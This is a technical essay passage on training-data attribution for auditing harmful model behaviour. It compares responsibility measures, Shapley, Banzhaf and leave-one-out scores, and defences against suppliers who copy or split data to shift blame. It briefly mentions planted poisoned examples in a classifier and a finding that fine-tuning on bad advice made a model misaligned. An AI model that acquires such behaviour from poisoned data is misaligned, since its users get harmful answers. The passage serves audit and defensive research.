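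Halpern describes the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test as perhaps the closest legal work to his own account. The test counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. Copy a1 passes because it is enough on its own to produce the 60 points, even though the rest of the dataset would produce them without it. If adding data never lowers the behaviour, an example passes for some level of the behaviour exactly when it isn't a null player.

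Order can matter too. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, but Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Most people would call only Suzy's throw the cause, although Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. A score based only on v(S) can't make this distinction between duplicate training examples, because v(S) doesn't record which copy the model learned from.

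### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern treat causation as a matter of degree. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each vote has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1.

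To apply this to training data, an auditor needs a yes-or-no outcome, such as "at least 60% of answers are harmful", and the changes are deletions of other examples. In the six-example dataset, a1 becomes decisive once a2 and a3 are gone. So k is 2, and each copy has degree 1/3. The results for c and d depend heavily on the chosen outcome:

| Outcome | a1, a2, a3 (each) | c, d (each) | e |
|---|---|---|---|
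| At least 80% harmful | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| At least 60% harmful | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Any harmful answers | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The Shapley value also gives each copy a third of the 60 points, but it often disagrees with the degree of responsibility. In the 11–0 election, each voter's Shapley value would be 1/11, while their degree of responsibility is 1/6. The Shapley value assumes that there is a total to divide, and it averages over models trained on subsets of every size. Degrees of responsibility aren't shares of a total, so they needn't sum to 1. They rest on the assumption that only the smallest set of deletions needed to make an example decisive matters, and that each deletion in that set counts equally.

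Bienvenu and colleagues criticise a similar measure used for databases. Suppose one example is enough to cause a behaviour, and two others are enough only together. Each of the three can be made decisive by deleting one of the others, so the measure gives each a degree of 1/2. The Shapley value gives the first example 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, which seems to describe their roles better.

The degree of responsibility is useful for clearing data because only non-causes of the chosen outcome score zero. If the outcome is "any harmful answers", the villain example x has degree 1/2, because deleting y makes it decisive. But the degree takes a lot of computation. With 6,000 examples, just checking whether deleting two others would make a given example decisive could mean testing about 18 million pairs. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that such causal definitions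 are hard to apply to the training of deep models, and instead estimates the effects of whole training stages.

Chockler and Halpern's measure fits human judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a counting game. The measure predicted their judgements better than a simple counterfactual test did. This is some reason to use it when explaining an audit to suppliers, but it doesn't show that the measure is a good guide to which examples to delete.

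Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what someone knew. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. A supplier whose data caused harm could similarly argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and no score based on v(S) can settle that dispute.

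### Using control examples

In practice, noise and approximation make almost every computed score differ from zero, even for harmless examples. An auditor can find out how much by scoring control examples that are already known, or at least strongly believed, to be harmless:

1. Before computing any scores, choose controls from the same training set that resemble the suspects in length, format and source.
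2. Score the controls and suspects in exactly the same way.
3. For each suspect, count the controls that score at least as high. If b of m controls do, a harmless example would rank this high with probability of about (b + 1)/(m + 1).
4. Allow for the number of suspects.

With 99 controls, the smallest possible probability is 1%, and about 60 of 6,000 harmless suspects would reach it by chance. An auditor who wants to expect no more than one false accusation needs about 6,000 controls.

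It can be hard to know that the controls are harmless. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) address this in *Under the Influence* by retraining small language models without the sentences that contain a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For example, if the new model no longer prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it must have learned that preference from the removed sentences. The remaining sentences act as controls and should show no systematic influence in favour of the correct version.

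Sindlinger and colleagues found that the highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the target property. Some of the examples without it may still be real influences. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues in which removing influential sentences that lacked the pattern hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. Retraining can also make a bad control look safe. A model trained only on c and e gives no harmful answers, but c is harmful when d is present.

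Scores from retraining need controls as well. *Attributing Cohen's d* (2026), which applies attribution to medical data, recommends comparing the effect of each removal with that of removing the same number of random examples, using the same seeds, and reporting the difference. *LoRIF* (2026) uses paired seeds to measure leave-one-out effects for 50 examples in a set of 1,024. Each pair of runs shares its starting weights and data order, so less of the difference between them is noise. Averaging over 50 seeds took 2,550 training runs.

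A suspect example that scores no higher than the controls may still be harmful if the method can't detect examples of its kind. To check, an auditor can plant examples known to cause some behaviour and see whether they outscore the controls. The 150 handwritten zeros were such a test, and the standard methods did badly on it. The planted examples should include several copies that are each enough to cause the behaviour, because leave-one-out could detect a single planted example but miss three copies, since removing one leaves two that still cause the behaviour.

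Low-scoring examples can also cause harm in combination. Paulo and colleagues found that a model trained only on low-influence bad advice still became misaligned. A developer should therefore test a large set of apparently harmless examples as a group before keeping it.

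## Symmetry: copies, split sources and the order of training

Symmetry requires that two examples get the same score if they have the same marginal effect in every subset. The intuition is that an auditor should judge an example by its effect on the model, regardless of who supplied it. Every semivalue satisfies symmetry, so the axiom doesn't help an auditor choose between leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores.

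Symmetry also holds approximately for close paraphrases. For any semivalue, the difference between the scores of examples i and j is

ψ_i − ψ_j = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i,j}} (w_|S| + w_|S|+1) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})]

and the weights in this sum add up to 1. If swapping an original for its paraphrase never changes the behaviour by more than 2 percentage points, their scores differ by at most 2 points.

Equal scores seem right when two people independently write the same bad advice, but less so when one copied the other or when one version entered training long before the other. Suppliers can also exploit equal treatment by changing how many separate items they submit.

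### Copies

Suppose a publisher wrote the dangerous medical advice in the six-example dataset, and a reseller sold the developer paraphrases of it. The publisher supplies one version and the reseller supplies several, each enough to add the full 60 points. The two firms' total scores, in percentage points, are:

| Reseller's versions | Shapley: reseller | Shapley: publisher | Banzhaf: reseller | Banzhaf: publisher | Leave-one-out: each firm |
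|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 0 |

The publisher's score falls as the reseller adds versions, although the publisher's own data and the model's behaviour stay the same.

*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) uses a similar example about payment. Two sellers offer identical data and each receive half the revenue. If one of them sells a second copy, its share rises to two thirds, although the buyer's model is no more accurate. The paper argues that Shapley's axioms are therefore inadequate for goods that anyone can copy freely, and adds a requirement, robustness to replication, that a seller should not earn more in total by submitting copies of its own data.

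Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, worked out which semivalues meet this requirement. They assume that a player adds less to a larger group, and that a copy adds nothing when another copy is already present. Submitting one extra copy then never lowers a player's total Shapley value and often raises it, because copying shifts weight towards small groups, where the player adds most. Suppose a player adds 3 when alone, 2 on average when one of two other players is present, and 1 when both are. Its Shapley value is the average of these, which is 2. After it copies itself once, the weights on the three numbers change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and its total rises to 7/3.

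The player's total Banzhaf value stays at 2 after one extra copy. After k extra copies, it is (k + 1)/2^k times the original, so it falls to 1.5 with two extra copies and to 1 with three. The leave-one-out score falls to 0 after one extra copy. Both methods therefore meet the requirement, and a seller has no reason to copy its own data.

When the score is used to assign blame, this supposed strength lets a supplier of harmful data lower its score by copying the data. Submitting everything twice would give the supplier a leave-one-out score of zero, and submitting five copies would cut its Banzhaf value by more than two thirds. An auditor needs the opposite guarantee, that copying never lowers a supplier's total, which the Shapley value provides under Han and colleagues' assumptions. But under the Shapley value, the publisher can still escape blame when other firms copy its text.

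Robustness to replication also doesn't protect the original author. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores remain vulnerable to "pure infringers", who only copy other people's valuable data. The reseller with one version is a pure infringer and gets exactly the publisher's score under all three methods. Any score based only on v(S) that satisfies symmetry must give the two equal scores.

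### Splitting one source into several

A supplier can also divide its data among several accounts without copying anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, call this kind of deception false-name manipulation and give an example. Suppliers A and B have data that are worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Supplier A then splits its data between two accounts, A1 and A2, so that the data have value only when A1, A2 and B are all included. Each account scores 1/3, and A's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With k accounts, A's total would be k/(k + 1).

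Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove an impossibility theorem. No payment rule can do both of the following in every game where adding data never lowers the value:

- pay each reported account exactly its Shapley value
- ensure that no supplier can increase its total payment by splitting into several accounts.

The conflict remains even if v can only be 0 or 1. But the first condition already fixes every payment, so the impossibility theorem shows only that suppliers can manipulate the Shapley value by splitting, which one example is enough to prove. It does not rule out rules that depart from the Shapley value, or markets that verify who owns each account. A fee for each account would also limit the problem, because every further account adds less to a supplier's share. In the example, the third account would raise A's share only from 67% to 75%.

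Unlike its Shapley share, A's total Banzhaf value doesn't rise when A splits into more accounts. With k accounts the total is k/2^k, which is 1/2 for one or two accounts and 3/8 for three. This resistance to splitting disappears if the auditor scales the scores to add up to the whole behaviour, for example to produce a bill. With two accounts for A, each of the three accounts has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so A's scaled share is 2/3, the same as under Shapley.

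Suppliers who face blame have different incentives from those who expect payment. In Burnat and Davidson's example, splitting increases A's blame under Shapley, so A would keep its data whole. Two firms with complementary data would gain by merging, since their combined blame would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. But if either half of A's data were enough when combined with B's, splitting would lower A's total Shapley value from 1/2 to 1/3 and raise B's to 2/3. With Banzhaf scores, A could divide its data in the original example among six accounts, all of them needed, and cut its total blame from 0.5 to about 0.09.

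### Scoring clusters instead of accounts

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to score groups of matching data:

1. Link any two submitted items that appear to be versions of the same thing, using evidence such as matching text, similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent an item's content) or records of where the data came from.
2. Treat each connected group of items as one cluster.
3. Replace each cluster with a standard representative, for instance a single copy.
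4. Compute Shapley, Banzhaf or other semivalues with the clusters as players.
5. Divide each cluster's score among the suppliers whose data it contains.

In the six-example dataset, a1, a2 and a3 form one cluster and the other examples stay separate. This cluster of medical advice scores 60 under leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf. Clustering removes the redundancy that made the three methods disagree about the copies, but the methods still disagree about c and d.

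Burnat and Davidson prove that a supplier gains nothing from a manipulation that leaves the clusters, their representatives and the supplier's total share of each cluster unchanged. The last condition is easy to violate. If the auditor divides a cluster's score equally among accounts, a supplier who shares the cluster with one other firm can raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by opening a second account.

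The test of the method used a simulated market of eight suppliers, each with 60 examples, where payments depended on a simple classifier's accuracy. One supplier tried several manipulations. For each one, the table gives the supplier's total payment as a multiple of what it would have received honestly, averaged over 50 random seeds.

| Scoring method | Duplicates spread over accounts | Clean split into three accounts |
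|---|---|---|
| Shapley, by account | 1.74 | 1.60 |
| Banzhaf, by account | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Shapley, by cluster of similar examples | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Shapley, by cluster with true owners known | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Clustering by similarity removed the gain from duplicates but not the gain from clean splits, in which the accounts hold different examples. Nothing in the content of those examples links the accounts, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as payment details or licences. Even when two accounts hold matching examples, the data alone can't show whether they belong to one supplier or to two independent ones.

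These results concern payment for useful data. If harmful data followed the same pattern, the Banzhaf row would mean that a supplier could avoid 30% of its blame by submitting duplicates.

Clustering can also increase the reward for copying. When Burnat and Davidson wrongly linked 40% of the unrelated pairs from different suppliers and divided each cluster equally among accounts, a supplier who submitted near-duplicates received 2.46 times its honest payment, compared with 1.71 times under plain Shapley. In an audit, a wrong link would make an innocent supplier share the blame for someone else's text.

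The right similarity threshold varies between datasets. With news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 removed the gain from near-duplicates, while thresholds of 0.95 and above left it at 1.78. With photographs, the method worked at 0.90 and above. These tests used only four suppliers with 50 examples each, so an auditor of a large fine-tuning set should plant some paraphrases and check that the chosen threshold detects them.

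### Adding up scores within a group

Lee and colleagues propose a different defence against clean splits. They show that when an auditor treats each supplier's whole dataset as one player, a supplier can expect to gain by splitting its dataset if all the data come from the same source and the benefit of more data levels off in a particular way. They call this a shell company attack. Their alternative, Faithful Group Shapley, computes a Shapley value for each example and gives a group the sum of its members' values, so a supplier's total stays the same when it moves examples between its accounts.

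They derive this rule from group versions of the four Shapley axioms plus a fifth, faithfulness, which requires a group's score to stay the same however the other examples are grouped. Adding up the members' Shapley values is the only method that satisfies all five.

To test the effect of splitting a source, researchers fine-tuned an image generator on logos from four brands, with 30 images each, and calculated each brand's share of the royalties for generated logos. They then split Google's images into a group of 20 and a group of 10, and did the same with Sprite's. When each group counted as a separate player in the Shapley calculation, the split substantially raised both brands' shares. For images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", Google and Sprite each received a larger share than Vodafone. With Faithful Group Shapley, the shares stayed stable.

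The method requires a lot of computation because it depends on values for individual examples. Lee and colleagues avoid estimating each value separately, but for a group that makes up a fixed fraction of the data, the number of models to train still grows slightly faster than the number of examples. The method also doesn't stop a supplier from copying other people's data, which Lee and colleagues describe as an open problem. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two defences by clustering the copies first, then adding up the clusters' Shapley values for each supplier.

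### Respecting the order of training

The ordinary Shapley value averages over every order of the examples, including orders in which a paraphrase comes before its original or fine-tuning comes before pretraining. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Asymmetric Data Shapley, which leaves out orders that contradict how the data was produced or used.

The auditor divides the data into groups D_1, ..., D_T and puts the groups in order. These could be originals followed by paraphrases, or successive stages of training. Only orders that finish each group before starting the next count towards the average. If U is all the data in the groups before D_t, the score of an example z in D_t is

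φ_z = (1/|D_t|) · Σ_{S ⊆ D_t∖{z}} [ v(U ∪ S ∪ {z}) − v(U ∪ S) ] / C(|D_t| − 1, |S|)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. This is an ordinary Shapley value within the group, starting from a model that has already trained on U. Symmetry still holds within a group but no longer between groups.

If the publisher's version comes first and the reseller's paraphrases second, the publisher scores 60 and the reseller 0, however many paraphrases the reseller adds. Zheng and colleagues show that, under ordinary Shapley, a broker who duplicates an entire dataset can receive half its total value, even though the duplicates don't change the model.

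Asymmetric Data Shapley also has a property called group efficiency. The scores in each group sum to the change that the group produced:

Σ_{z ∈ D_t} φ_z = v(U ∪ D_t) − v(U)

In the three-stage model from the section on efficiency, the rate of harmful answers went from 0 to 30%, then 5%, then 25%, so the stages' totals are 30, −25 and 20 percentage points. A developer who saved a checkpoint after each stage can measure these totals for that training run without retraining. Only dividing a stage's total among its examples requires more models.

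Zheng and colleagues tested the rankings on three small datasets that combined original and synthetic examples, removing up to 30% of the synthetic examples and retraining. Accuracy improved more when they removed the examples that Asymmetric Data Shapley ranked lowest than when they removed those that ordinary Shapley or leave-one-out ranked lowest. This is reasonable evidence that the method can identify useless synthetic data when the originals stay in the training set.

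They also simulated a firm that fine-tuned language models of up to eight billion parameters over 30 rounds, buying one of three small datasets in each round. Choosing by Asymmetric Data Shapley led to lower errors than choosing by leave-one-out or at random. But every choice was between datasets in the same round, where the method is an ordinary Shapley value starting from the current model, so the experiment doesn't show that ordering the stages improves attribution.

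*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows more detailed orderings. An auditor can specify that a particular paraphrase must follow a particular original, without placing either before or after unrelated examples. The auditor can also weight each example to reflect considerations such as trust or legal risk, and examples with higher weights are more likely to come late among the allowed orders. For instance, if c has weight 1, d has weight 3 and there are no ordering constraints, d comes after c in three quarters of cases, so d gets 15 of their joint 20 points and c gets 5.

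A higher weight has the opposite effect on a copy, because the later a copy comes, the more likely it is that another version is already present. The weights are therefore not a direct way to raise or lower blame. Lee and colleagues suggest varying one weight while holding the rest fixed, to see how much an example's score depends on it. An auditor could use this to identify suppliers whose blame depends on a debatable judgement.

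Both methods require someone to know the true order. Burnat and Davidson note that Priority-Aware Shapley cannot check whether suppliers report the order honestly. A supplier will claim to have written the original if they expect payment, or to have copied it if they expect blame.

### Blaming a stage of training

Zhang and colleagues, in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect by asking how the final model would behave if that stage's updates had not happened but all the other stages had still run. This is a leave-one-out score for a stage. For the last stage it equals the total from Asymmetric Data Shapley, but for earlier stages the two can differ greatly. Suppose the data from two stages together produce 60 points of harmful behaviour:

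| Method | Either stage is enough: earlier / later | Both stages are needed: earlier / later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley, stages as players | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley | 60 / 0 | 0 / 60 |
| Skipping one stage | 0 / 0 | 60 / 60 |

When either stage alone is enough, Asymmetric Data Shapley, like the in-run scores, gives a sensible account of what happened but is a poor guide to repair. When both stages are needed, it puts all the blame on the later one, as the audit of fine-tuning alone did in the earlier example of the harmful persona. Priority-Aware Shapley has the same limitation when one example must precede another, because an example can receive credit for a joint effect only if no other example in the combination must come after it.

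If a behaviour needs two training stages, skipping either one correctly shows that removing it would prevent the behaviour, but this method misses redundant stages. An auditor could use both methods and treat a disagreement as a sign that the stages interact.

Zhang and colleagues estimate a stage's effect without retraining. They calculate how each update changed the weights, follow that change through all the later updates using gradients and curvature, and add up the results for the stage. The calculation includes momentum, weight decay and changes in the learning rate. They used this method to find stages that had taught image classifiers and toxicity detectors to rely on misleading patterns. But the estimate assumes that each change is small and ignores interactions between updates. Skipping a whole stage of a language model's training is a large change, so an auditor should check an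 important result by skipping that stage and rerunning the later ones.

### Choosing the unit of an audit

Symmetry treats units equally but doesn't determine what counts as a unit. The choice of unit can matter more than the choice of semivalue. A developer might store a ten-turn conversation as one example or as ten. If a behaviour needs all ten turns and one other example, the conversation's Shapley share is 1/2 when it counts as one unit and 10/11 when it counts as ten. Faithful Group Shapley doesn't solve this problem, because it adds up the values of whatever units the auditor starts with.

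Larger groups can be just as arbitrary. In their work on Faithful Group Shapley, Lee and colleagues grouped 442 patients' records by different combinations of sex, age and body mass index, and scored each group's contribution to a model that predicted diabetes progression. When they treated each group as a single player, each of the three age categories ranked as the most valuable under at least one grouping. When they added up individual patients' scores instead, the youngest category always ranked first.

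Clusters are usually a better unit than single examples for finding the cause of a behaviour or choosing what to delete. A developer who wants to remove a lesson has to remove every version of it. Grouping examples by similar wording will miss some versions, so an auditor should also try grouping them by topic or by the model that generated them.

The source is the natural unit for dividing a cost, since suppliers pay it. The developer should record who supplied each item and who copied whom before anyone has a reason to lie about it. An auditor who treats suppliers as players should also merge accounts with a common owner before calculating anything.

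The training stage is a good place to start an audit, although it is too large a unit for most repairs. Measuring the behaviour at saved checkpoints takes little computation and shows when it appeared, which can narrow the search from trillions of tokens to a few thousand fine-tuning examples. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts depend on earlier training, so a rise in the behaviour during that stage doesn't prove that the cause began there. The auditor can test whether a suspect stage depends on earlier training by running the same stage on a different starting model. If the behaviour doesn't appear in that model, the earlier data may be partly responsible.

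## Linearity: adding scores across prompts and across examples

Linearity lets an auditor add up one example's scores for different behaviour measures. If a measure is an average over several prompts, an example's score for that measure is the average of its scores for the individual prompts. This holds for every semivalue and for influence functions, for any model.

Additivity over examples is a different claim, and it is an assumption about the model. It says that removing a group of examples T changes the behaviour by the sum of the group's scores:

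v(D) − v(D∖T) = Σ_{i ∈ T} φ_i

A method can satisfy the linearity axiom while this equation fails badly. Shapley values are linear, but in the six-example dataset the values of two copies sum to 40 points, and deleting both changes nothing.

### Averages over prompts

Suppose the behaviour measure is the average harm rate over m prompts, where v_p(S) is the share of harmful answers to prompt p. Then

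v(S) = (1/m) Σ_p v_p(S), so φ_i(v) = (1/m) Σ_p φ_i(v_p)

An auditor can therefore score every example once for each prompt and keep the results in a table. For 6,000 examples and 44 prompts, the table has 264,000 entries. If one prompt turns out to be ambiguous, the auditor can drop its column and average the rest. They can also give medical prompts more weight, or compare the examples behind medical harm with those behind financial harm, without training another model or computing more gradients. The same reasoning applies to averages over judges and random seeds.

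Some common adjustments break linearity. Cosine scores divide by the length of the behaviour gradient, which differs between prompts. Suppose the behaviour gradients for two prompts are (10, 0) and (0, 1), and two training examples have loss gradients of (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Averaged over the prompts, the dot product scores are 5 and 0.5, but both cosine scores are 0.5. An auditor who wants cosine scores for the average harm rate should average the behaviour gradients first and then take the cosine.

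### Verdicts

A regulator may care more about a verdict, such as "more than 10% of answers are harmful", than about the average harm rate. Applying that threshold to the average can give a different result from applying it to each prompt and averaging the verdicts. If two prompts have harm rates of 0% and 16%, the average is 8%, which is under the limit even though the second prompt is over it. Linearity still holds for weighted sums of verdicts, but it can't be used to calculate an example's score for the overall verdict from its scores for each prompt.

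The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. The next table gives Shapley values for the six-example dataset, where a true verdict counts as 1 and a false verdict as 0.

| Behaviour measure | a1, a2, a3 (each) | c, d (each) | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, in percentage points | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| More than 10% harmful | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| More than 70% harmful | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0 |

Any one copy is enough to pass 10%, so the copies get most of the credit for that verdict. Passing 70% takes both c and d but only one of the three copies, so c and d get most of the credit.

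Verdicts also work poorly with the methods that need less compute. Every leave-one-out score for the 10% verdict is zero, because no single deletion brings the harm rate anywhere near 10%. Influence functions don't work at all, because a verdict's gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

Thresholds are harmless if the auditor applies them to individual answers before averaging. Paulo and colleagues do this when they count the answers that score below 3. For a verdict on the whole model, the simplest solution is to attribute the harm rate and report the verdict separately.

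### Why summed scores mispredict the removal of a group

A toy model has a single weight b, which is how reckless its financial advice is. Two of its four training examples have recklessness 4 and two have 0, and training sets b to the average recklessness, 2.

Deleting one reckless example leaves an average of 4/3, so each has a leave-one-out score of about 0.67. The two scores sum to 1.33, but deleting both examples lowers b by 2, to 0. Influence functions underestimate this fall even more, giving 0.5 for each example and 1 for the pair.

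Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for models with one weight. In this case it reduces to

fall in b = Σ_{s ∈ T} (y_s − b) / (n − |T|)

where y_s is the recklessness of example s. The top of the fraction adds up over examples. The bottom is the number of examples left to resist the change, and it shrinks as the group grows. Deleting one reckless example gives 2/3, while deleting both gives 4/2.

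Summed scores can also be too high, as when the leave-one-out scores of c and d count their joint 20 points twice. For any pair of examples,

v(D) − v(D∖{i, j}) = LOO_i + LOO_j − I_ij

where I_ij = v(D) − v(D∖{i}) − v(D∖{j}) + v(D∖{i, j}) is the interaction between them. It is −0.67 for the two reckless examples and 20 for c and d. A group of 100 examples has 4,950 such pairs, as well as interactions among larger sets.

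These errors can be very large. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in linear regression, deleting all k copies of an example has k(1 − h)/(1 − kh) times the effect of deleting one. Here h is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the example determines the model's prediction for itself. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09, deleting them all has 91 times the effect of deleting one. The paper also gives a case where deleting the two examples with the highest individual effects has less effect than deleting just one of them.

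### How well sums work in practice

Despite these problems, summed influence scores can rank groups well. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, containing 0.25% to 25% of the data. They built most groups from similar examples that would act together. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. On another dataset, where each group was the work of one crowdworker, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86.

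This suggests that an auditor could use sums to decide which supplier's data to investigate first, but not to predict how far the harm rate would fall if that data were removed. Even the ranking isn't guaranteed, since Koh and colleagues constructed groups whose predicted effects had the wrong sign. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a term for interactions within a group. This improved the estimates for linear models, but the estimates for deep networks weren't good with or without the term.

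The Newton step gives a more accurate estimate by recalculating the curvature without the removed group. It gives exactly the right answer for the two reckless examples, but every new group needs its own calculation, and a group's score is no longer the sum of its examples' scores. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) prove in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that, for a simple kind of logistic regression, the Newton step is much more accurate than summed influence when the model has many more weights than the group has examples.

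The same researchers also argue for keeping additivity, because it makes influential groups easy to find. If effects add up, the most influential group of 100 examples is the 100 with the highest scores. Their method in *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) takes a Newton step for each example separately and adds the results. On five datasets, for groups of up to 5% of the data, these sums were much closer to the results of retraining than ordinary influence functions were. The method still ignores interactions between examples, so for the two reckless examples it predicts a fall of 1.33, the same as the sum of their leave-one-out scores.

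Without additivity, the most influential group of examples is hard to find. Konrad and Kuschnig estimate that checking every group of 10 in a dataset of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group. Hu and colleagues found that deleting the top example, recalculating the scores and repeating usually finds a more influential group than taking the top scores all at once. But in an example by Konrad and Kuschnig with five data points, this step-by-step search misses the best group of three. Removing the three leftmost points flattens the fitted line completely, but a different point has the largest effect by itself, so the search removes that one first. Konrad and Kuschnig's own algorithm finds the best group exactly, but only when the behaviour depends on one weight through a formula like the one above.

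Interactions matter for language models as well. *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing pretraining texts by their individual influence with choosing them by their joint influence. The two selections diverged after about a hundred texts. In one example, much like c and d, a problem that uses the greatest common divisor and a definition of that term strengthened each other.

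Yu and colleagues then trained a small model to predict these interactions and used it to select data for a 412-million-parameter language model. Its average benchmark score was 0.235, compared with 0.227 when they ignored interactions and 0.214 with random data. Selecting by individual scores alone therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement over random data. These experiments chose data to improve general ability, and harmful examples may interact more or less strongly than the examples tested here.

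### Scoring a group by the information it provides

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score whole groups directly. Their score for a group T is the increase in uncertainty about the model's output for a query when T is missing from the training data:

score(T) = H(output | D∖T) − H(output | D)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A trained network gives a definite output, so the method replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model built from its gradients. The score is half the logarithm of the ratio of the output's variance without T to its variance with T.

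They also propose a score that takes less compute, the reduction in uncertainty from training on T alone. Suppose the output has a variance of 1 before training, one relevant example reduces it to 1/2, and a second copy of that example reduces it to 1/3. The first copy provides 0.5 bits of information and the second only 0.29, so the pair scores 0.79 bits, whereas adding their individual scores would give 1 bit. An auditor who uses this score to build a group one example at a time will therefore tend to pick examples that add new information.

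In one test, Tailor and colleagues planted a small pattern and a wrong label in 1% of the images used to train a classifier. Each test image with the pattern had 50 relevant training images. The top 50 images by information loss included all of them, while EK-FAC influence found about 6%. But simply comparing the network's internal representations of the images found 98.5%, so this result is weak evidence for scoring groups jointly.

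They also removed the top-ranked examples and retrained to see whether correct predictions became wrong. Their methods did best on clothing images and about as well as TRAK on another set of images. On a text classification task, EK-FAC did better when they removed few examples.

The method's scores have no sign and depend on the inputs of the training examples but not on their labels, which is a serious limitation for audits. An example that teaches a model to give dangerous advice could get the same score as one that teaches it to refuse. The method might help an auditor find a varied set of relevant examples, but the auditor would need another way to tell which ones cause harm.

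### When Shapley values are no better than chance

Interactions also limit what anyone can learn from exact Shapley values. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that, without assumptions about v, no rule that uses only the Shapley values can guarantee better results than a coin flip when choosing which of two training sets would produce the better model.

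This is because very different value functions can have the same Shapley values. The table adapts their example to an audit of three suppliers, with harm rates in percentage points. Each supplier's data teaches a separate harmful habit in one case, while A and B teach the same habits in the other.

| Data used | Separate habits | Overlapping habits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only, or B only | 20 | 40 |
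| C only | 20 | 20 |
| A and B | 40 | 40 |
| A and C, or B and C | 40 | 60 |
| All three | 60 | 60 |

Every supplier has a Shapley value of 20 in both cases. But removing B's data lowers the harm rate by 20 points if the habits are separate and by nothing if they overlap, so the developer can't use the Shapley values to predict which will happen.

Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to other semivalues, including leave-one-out and Banzhaf values. This needs some qualification for leave-one-out scores, which by definition show the effect of removing any one supplier. In the overlapping case they are 0, 0 and 20. The Shapley value also determines one comparison, between all the data and none, because it satisfies efficiency.

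The theorem covers every possible v, including ones that no real training procedure would produce. The same work also identifies conditions under which Shapley values select the best subset of any given size. The main one is that v has the form

v(S) = F(w_0 + Σ_{i ∈ S} w_i)

where each example has a fixed weight w_i and F never decreases. F can be a threshold, so a verdict causes no trouble here if the quantity underneath it is additive.

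Shapley values also work well when a dataset mixes clearly good and bad examples. If swapping a suspect example for a harmless one never raises the harm rate, whatever else is in the training set, then deleting as many of the highest-scoring examples as there are suspects gives the lowest harm rate possible for that number of deletions. The six-example dataset doesn't meet this condition, because swapping a1 for c in a training set of a1, a2 and d raises the model's harm rate from 60% to 80%.

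The experiments fit this account. Wang and colleagues used Shapley values to choose training data for logistic regression. On clean datasets, the chosen subsets were about as good as random ones and far worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. After they mislabelled many examples, the Shapley subsets nearly matched or beat the best random ones. Shapley values should therefore help an auditor more when a few poisoned examples sit in an ordinary dataset than when every example is similar bad advice.

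An auditor can partly check this in advance. Wang and colleagues fitted a function of the form above to the subsets they had already measured while estimating the Shapley values. Selecting data by Shapley value usually worked better when the function fitted more closely.

### Nonlinear scores

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* traces this kind of failure to linearity. With v(∅) fixed at 0, a dataset of six examples has 63 other values of v(S), one for each nonempty subset S. Any linear method reduces these to six scores, so many changes to v leave all the scores the same. The paper proves that, with three or more players (here, examples), such changes can alter which order of adding the players is best.

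It also gives an example with two four-player games. In each game, adding the players from highest to lowest Shapley value is the best possible order, as measured by the total of v after each addition. When the two games are added together, the order given by the Shapley values is the worst possible. Adding the scores doesn't cause this error, because calculating the Shapley values directly from the combined game gives the same order. The numbers in the example came from a random search, not from trained models.

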